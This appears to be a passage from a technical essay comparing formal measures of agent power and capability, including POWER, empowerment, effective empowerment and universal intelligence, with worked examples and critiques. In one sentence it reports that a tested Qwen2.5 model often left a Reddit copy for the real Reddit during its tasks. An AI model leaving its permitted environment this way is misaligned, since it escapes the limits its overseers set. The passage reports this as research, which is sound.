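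An agent's effective empowerment can change because the agent changes or because its environment does. When the grid-world agent lost its written reasoning, the boxes, the possible moves and the channel capacity all stayed the same, and only its way of choosing changed. After a successful login, the model is the same, but many more pages respond to it. Someone watching a deployed agent's effective empowerment rise couldn't tell whether the agent had become better at choosing or had obtained a password.

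Channel capacity would help separate the effects of reasoning and access, because better reasoning doesn't change it but a login can raise it. Song and colleagues could compute it for the games, which have few states and moves. A website has far more pages and possible inputs, so there they made estimates only from what the agents did.

Even with both numbers, the login can't be attributed wholly to the agent or wholly to the environment. The agent needed memory and a strong enough model to obtain the password, and the password then changed what any agent using that session could do.

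### Why a perfect agent can score zero

A more basic weakness of effective empowerment is that an agent with a known goal and a deterministic policy generates no directed information, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove. An observer who knows the policy can predict each action from the states so far, so the action adds no information.

If the robot's sensors show only whether the safe is open, and the safe opens after one sequence of ten presses, a robot that solves the puzzle opens it every time, and its presses carry 0 bits of information. A robot that presses at random opens the safe once in 1,024 attempts, and its presses carry about 0.011 bits. The score also ranks the people with the two buttons in reverse order of skill. If everyone wants to go to the garden, the person who never errs generates 0 bits, the one who errs one time in ten generates 0.47, and the coin-tosser generates 1.

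The perfect chooser no longer scores zero when its goal varies. If the garden and the library are equally likely goals and the estimator doesn't see which one applies, the chooser scores 1 bit. Goals vary in Song and colleagues' games, where they are random, and on the websites, where there are many different tasks. The recordings depend on these goals, even though the formula contains none and Song and colleagues call their measure "goal-agnostic".

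Even when goals vary, the score doesn't measure skill. With both goals in play, the perfect chooser, the person who errs one time in ten and the coin-tosser all score 1 bit. Effective empowerment tracks performance only if weak agents tend to take actions that make little difference, such as going round in a loop or trying to walk through a box.

In some of Song and colleagues' tests, high scores did not reflect success at the tasks. On retail tasks in a customer-service benchmark called τ-bench, where the three models succeeded 3% to 7% of the time, the smaller versions of Qwen2.5 scored higher than the largest. The smaller versions invented many different invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message. In tests on a copy of Reddit, a larger Qwen2.5 model left the copy in 40.6% of its runs, often for the real Reddit. The variety of pages it reached there inflated its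 score while it failed its tasks.

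## Affordances or capability: the arguments

Effective empowerment has its faults, but it can at least differ between two agents in the same situation. POWER, attainable utility and empowerment can't. This is the basis for an argument that they describe what a situation offers to an agent, and leave out what the agent can do with it:

1. A measure that takes a maximum over policies gives the same result for all agents with the same interface in the same situation.
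2. Capability is what differs between such agents.
3. Such a measure therefore does not track capability.

Premise 1 is mathematical. Agents with the same interface have the same set of policies. If the goals, the dynamics and the discount rate or horizon are also the same, those policies have the same values, so the maximum is the same. The premise holds only if the maximum covers every policy the interface allows, not just those an agent could think of.

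Most of the disagreement is about premise 2, which is a definition. The definition matches how chess ratings are ordinarily used, to compare players who have the same pieces and legal moves.

POWER is still an upper limit on what any agent with that interface can obtain on average, so a robot in a dead end gains nothing from a better planner. POWER might also correlate with capability across many machines, if engineers tend to put their best software in the robots with the most arms, but that correlation wouldn't help compare two copies of the same robot that run different software.

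### The body belongs to the agent

All these measures depend on parts of the agent, such as its legs, motors and sensors. In the title of their 2005 paper, Klyubin and colleagues call empowerment an "agent-centric" measure of control. They count only effects that the agent itself can perceive. A neurosurgeon might notice that a person can make a particular neuron fire, but this ability adds nothing to the person's empowerment unless they perceive a result.

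Their example of an animal in total darkness shows how closely selection for empowerment would fit a body to its environment. The animal's eyes add nothing to its empowerment, so selection would remove them if they used energy. If the animal could produce a flash that its eyes detect, selection would keep the eyes, even if flashing in the dark were useless in the ordinary sense.

"Agent-centric" therefore refers to the agent's point of view. The formula leaves out how the agent chooses its actions. Klyubin and colleagues instead assume an agent that has "free will" (their quotation marks) and can perform any sequence of actions.

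They credit Gibson, who held that an affordance is neither simply objective nor simply subjective. In 1984 the psychologist William Warren measured how one affordance depends on the body. Short and tall people both judged that they could climb a step without using their hands if its height was at most about 0.88 of their leg length. By this ratio, a 75 cm step affords climbing to someone with 95 cm legs, whose limit is about 84 cm, but not to someone with 80 cm legs, whose limit is about 70 cm.

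Suppose two robots start below a 75 cm step that only the longer-legged one can climb, with one resting place below the step and another on top. If the rewards for the two places are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the short-legged robot has a POWER of 1/2 and the long-legged one 2/3. The step is the same for both, so POWER does not describe the environment alone.

The argument still holds despite this objection because premise 1 compares agents with the same body. Two robots with 95 cm legs both have a POWER of 2/3, even if one has never learned to climb and falls whenever it tries.

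The philosopher Anthony Chemero would treat that failure as a difference in affordances, because he defines affordances as relations between features of the environment and an animal's abilities. On this definition, leg length is only a convenient stand-in for the ability to climb, since people with equally long legs can differ in strength and flexibility. Climbing the step isn't an affordance for the robot that always falls, and a winning move may not be one for a chess novice. POWER and empowerment measure affordances in Warren's sense, scaled to the body, but not in Chemero's.

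### Optimal policies as a model of very capable agents

Turner and colleagues call optimal policies a reasonable formalisation of "highly intelligent agents". If they are right, POWER measures how much a highly intelligent agent could achieve, which sounds like capability.

An optimal agent obtains exactly its POWER, averaged over goals. But its skill is always at the maximum, so its POWER can change only if its situation or its body changes. As agents get closer to optimal, POWER predicts their results better, and the results depend less on which agent is acting. For example, two programs that play perfect chess get the same result from the same position against the same opponent.

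*General agents need world models* takes a different approach to capability, defining a general agent as one whose regret, the shortfall from the best possible performance, stays within a limit for a large set of simple goals. Regret can differ between agents with the same interface, so it fits premise 2.

Regret also helps show when POWER ranks situations correctly for an imperfect agent. Suppose an agent's average shortfall, on the scale of POWER, is never more than d. It gets at least 2/3 − d in a state where POWER is 2/3, and at most 1/2 in a state where POWER is 1/2. The state with more POWER is therefore better for this agent whenever d is below 1/6. In the example with the huge action set, POWER was 3/4 in one next state and 2/3 in the other, a difference of only 1/12. The partly informed agent fell short by 1/4 in the state with more POWER, which was enough to reverse the ranking.

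*General agents need world models* also proves a result that makes agents harder to separate from their environments. An algorithm can approximately reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities from only the policy of an agent with limited regret. The reconstruction becomes more accurate as the agent performs better or can achieve more complex goals. A very capable agent's policy therefore contains a description of the environment in which it is capable.

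### Potential and performance

One might object that capability means what an agent could do, whatever it does at present, as a grandmaster can still play chess well even while asleep. On this view, a maximum over policies is the right way to capture capability. Salge and colleagues write that empowerment measures an agent's ability to "potentially" change its future, whether or not it does so. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, similarly call empowerment a measure of possibility.

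Potential depends on how much has to change first. Waking a sleeping pianist takes seconds, while teaching someone who has never played takes years, even if their hands are just as good. Yet both could physically press the right keys in the right order, so both have a policy that plays the sonata, and a maximum over policies is the same for both.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) discuss the similar problem of whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and say the answer depends on the time allowed. Solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, while solving it in the very long run may take little intelligence, because an agent could try a vast number of solutions. A maximum over policies requires even less of the agent, since the policies include one that gives the right solution without any search.

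Philosophers' distinction between general and specific ability doesn't rescue the objection. If we add a beginner who has never learned to serve to the example of the trained tennis player, the possible cases are:

| Player | General ability | Specific ability | Some policy would produce a serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, on court with a racquet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trained, without a racquet | Yes | No | No |
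| Beginner, on court with a racquet | No | No | Yes |
| Beginner, without a racquet | No | No | No |

A measure that maximises over policies agrees with the last column, which matches neither kind of ability. The measure depends on the racquet and the court but not on the training.

The philosopher Peter Morriss makes a related distinction between ability and ableness. Ableness is what someone can do as things stand, so a cook without an oven has the ability to bake but not the ableness. Policy-relative POWER and individual power are close to ableness because they depend on both the agent's own way of choosing and its actual situation. POWER also depends on the actual situation, but it assumes the agent chooses optimally.

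### Knowledge and skill as new options

Suppose a woman is standing in front of a locked safe. She can turn its dial to any number, but she doesn't know the sequence of three numbers from 0 to 99 that opens it. She can make all the necessary movements, so in one sense she can open the safe, but in another sense she can't. If a friend tells her the combination, she seems to gain an option, although her hands and the safe haven't changed. This suggests that a measure of options may include capability after all.

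Empowerment can change in this case, as it did for the robot that couldn't tell how its lamp was wired. If the woman can sense only whether the safe is open, her empowerment is 0 bits while she considers all one million combinations equally likely, and 1 bit once she knows the right one. Klyubin and colleagues allow for this by adding a "context", which represents what the agent knows about the state of its surroundings. POWER also changes if the maximum covers only policies that use what she knows, as with the lottery ticket.

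If the friend instead gives her an equation whose solution is the combination, her empowerment is 1 bit whether or not she can solve it, as with the puzzle on the robot's safe. These measures can include what an agent knows, but not how well it reasons from that knowledge.

A modeller could also count solving the equation and dialling the answer as a single action, like the practised routine at the robot's safe. This is consistent with premise 1, because people who can perform that action then have a different interface from people who can't. But the modeller has to find out who can perform it before calculating anything, so the skill is an input to the measure, not a result.

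Learning can change the environment as well. When a student pilot passes the exam and gets a licence, airlines respond differently to the same job application, which may raise the pilot's POWER. Someone who flies equally well but never took the exam doesn't get this increase.

### What the authors think they are measuring

People who use these measures describe them differently. Turner published a version of his Pac-Man post on his website under the title *MDPs are not subjective*. In his argument, the "agent architecture" includes only how states and actions are encoded, not how well the agent plans.

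Takahashi and Hayashi call empowerment a property of the "agent–environment interface". They say it isn't meant to score a particular controller, since any actual policy may achieve less than the capacity. But they also call it a "system-level capability", meaning what the body makes physically possible. This is a reasonable use of "capability", but premise 2 uses the word differently.

Their own measure, empowerment per joule, does depend on the controller. It divides the information that actions can send by the energy this takes, and they recommend counting the energy used for computing as well as for movement. Suppose two identical robots can each send 2 bits, using 10 joules for movement. If one robot's computer uses 10 joules and the other's uses 30, the robots get 0.1 and 0.05 bits per joule. This difference reflects the controllers' energy use, not how well they choose actions.

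Song and colleagues propose empowerment as "a proxy for general agentic capability". They can do so because they calculate it under the agent's own policy, so premise 1 doesn't apply. They also cite a theoretical reason, which is that effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the average discounted reward if rewards are uniformly distributed across states. Under that assumption, a high score guarantees a certain level of performance, but a very capable agent could still score low.

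They acknowledge other limits too. In a salary negotiation, for example, one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones. They add that effective empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence, such as changing what other agents believe.

These descriptions conflict less than they seem. Klyubin and colleagues, Turner, and Takahashi and Hayashi all include the agent's interface but leave out how it chooses. Song and colleagues include how it chooses, but they use a different formula.

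### Two robots in two buildings

Replacing the maximum with an agent's own policy lets a measure reflect capability, but it doesn't produce a single ranking of agents. Suppose robots P and Q have the same sensors and ten buttons. P can plan any number of steps ahead but knows and uses only buttons 1 to 3. Q knows all ten but plans only one press ahead.

Two buildings, a gallery and a tower, each have a hall and five rooms. A robot that enters a room stays there. In the gallery, all five rooms open off the hall. Buttons 1 and 2 lead to two of them, and buttons 8, 9 and 10 lead to the other three. In the tower, only two rooms open off the hall, and buttons 1 and 2 lead to them. From the hall, button 3 takes the robot up to a landing, where buttons 1, 2 and 3 lead to the other three rooms. All other buttons do nothing.

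Each goal assigns independent rewards between 0 and 1 to the rooms and no reward to the hall or landing. With gamma close to 1, both halls have a POWER of 5/6, the average of the largest of five such rewards.

P can reach all five rooms in the tower but only two in the gallery, because it doesn't know the other three buttons. Q can reach all five in the gallery. In the tower it never goes up to the landing, because the landing itself offers no reward and Q doesn't look beyond it.

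| Building | POWER | Policy-relative POWER of P | Policy-relative POWER of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | 5/6 | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| Gallery | 5/6 | 2/3 | 5/6 |

P does better in the tower and Q does better in the gallery, so neither robot is more capable in both. The buildings can't be ranked either, because the tower is better for P and the gallery is better for Q. Each robot averages 3/4 over the two buildings, and each building averages 3/4 over the two robots, so all the variation in the last two columns comes from how well each robot suits each building.

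Empowerment does not distinguish P from Q in either building. Over two presses, it is 2.81 bits for both in the tower, where a robot can end up in seven places, and 2.58 bits for both in the gallery, where it can end up in six.

Some agents can still be ranked. If someone teaches P the other seven buttons, it gets 5/6 in both buildings and is at least as good as Q everywhere. Chess champion Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue, the computer that beat him in 1997, are harder to rank. Legg and Hutter write that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless without considerable human help.

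To rank P and Q overall, we have to decide how much weight to give each building. P ranks higher if the tower gets more than half the weight, and Q ranks higher if the gallery does.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter propose a weighting that covers every environment a computer could simulate. They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formally as:

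Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment, and V(μ, π) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each environment determines its own rewards, so the sum also covers different goals.

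POWER fixes the environment and maximises over policies, while universal intelligence fixes the policy and averages over environments. Moving a robot from an open hall into a cupboard therefore lowers its POWER but doesn't change its universal intelligence. Giving the robot a better planner can raise its universal intelligence but not its POWER.

The formula has no discount rate because Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition that didn't depend on one. They point out that for any planning horizon, some task requires a longer one. Limiting the total reward to 1 keeps the sum finite without discounting.

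Legg and Hutter couldn't give every environment the same weight, because there are infinitely many. They halve the weight for each extra bit of complexity, which expresses Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. In one of their examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes, one after another, and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets each note by answering yes. After twelve rounds, yes is clearly the intelligent answer, but in the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who gives it. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter want a test that rewards sensible inference on average, even if such inference sometimes fails.

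The weighting can determine whether P or Q scores higher. Suppose only the two buildings count, and the shortest descriptions are 20 bits for the tower and 23 bits for the gallery. The tower then gets eight times as much weight, and P averages 0.81 against 0.69 for Q. If the gallery had the shorter description by the same margin, the scores would be reversed.

The programming language, or more exactly the reference machine that runs the programs, can affect which description is shorter. Legg and Hutter argue that the choice of machine makes little difference to complexity, because translating between machines adds at most a fixed number of bits. But the weights are powers of two, so a 10-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

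Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the weighting of environments can affect a policy's score. They consider a weighting that gives 0.999 of the total to an environment where one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. Policies that start with the good action all score above 0.999 and those that start with the bad one all score below 0.001, whatever else they can do.

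Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some choice of machine brings its score as close as we like to the maximum. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the machine it was defined with, can score close to zero on another. They conclude that this measure of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say they should count as unnatural, but no one has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One attempt weighted machines by how easily they can simulate each other, but the equations had no solution. Requiring a short translation to some standard machine still leaves the standard machine to be chosen.

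Other critics object to favouring simplicity at all. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine an agent's score almost completely, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for weighting those environments.

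POWER similarly requires choosing a goal distribution, and neither choice follows from the mathematics. The table below classifies the measures by what they fix, average and maximise. Its last column shows whether two agents with the same interface can get different results when everything outside them is the same, including the goals and the discount rate or horizon.

| Measure | Fixes | Averages or sums over | Maximises over | Can differ between agents with the same interface |
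|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | State, dynamics, discount rate | Goals | Policies, separately for each goal | No |
| Attainable utility, calculated exactly | State, dynamics, discount rate, one goal | Chance events only | Policies | No |
| Empowerment | State, dynamics, horizon | Chance events only | Probabilities of action sequences | No |
| Policy-relative POWER | State, dynamics, discount rate, the agent's policy for each goal | Goals | Nothing | Yes |
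| Individual power | State, dynamics, a model of the person's behaviour | Goals | Nothing | Yes |
| Effective empowerment | Dynamics, discount rate, the agent's policy | States the agent meets, steps ahead | Nothing | Yes |
| Universal intelligence | The agent's policy | Environments, including their goals | Nothing | Yes |
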